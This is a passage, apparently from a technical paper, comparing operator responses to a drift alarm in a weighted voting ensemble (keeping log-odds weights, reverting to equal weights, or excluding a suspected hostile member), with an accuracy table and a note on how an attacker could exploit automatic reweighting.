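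Stan and Napoletano recommend that, after an alarm, the operator replace the confusion matrices with one reliability value per member until the matrices can be refitted. This simpler rule recovers faster at first, but its accuracy is still poor when only a fifth of the data shows the change. Returning to equal weights goes further by discarding the outdated scores altogether.

The best response depends on whether the operator knows which member changed. Suppose one strong member of the seven turns hostile.

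| Response | Accuracy if the alarm is right | Accuracy if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the log-odds weights | 0.614 | 0.933 |
| Return to equal weights | 0.648 | 0.866 |
| Exclude the suspected member | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Excluding a suspected faulty member is far better than returning to equal weights, which still gives it a full vote. Accuracy after exclusion is 0.900 because the remaining strong member outweighs the five weak ones together. Equal weights make more sense when the operator knows that something has changed but not in which member.

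An attacker can also exploit an automatic return to equal weights. If a hostile weak member changes its behaviour enough to set off the alarm, switching from log-odds weights to equal weights lowers the group's probability of being right from 0.896 to 0.752. Excluding that member instead raises it to 0.927. Neither response helps against a hostile role that has rotated among the members from the start, because the old and new answers then look alike and the alarm does not go off.
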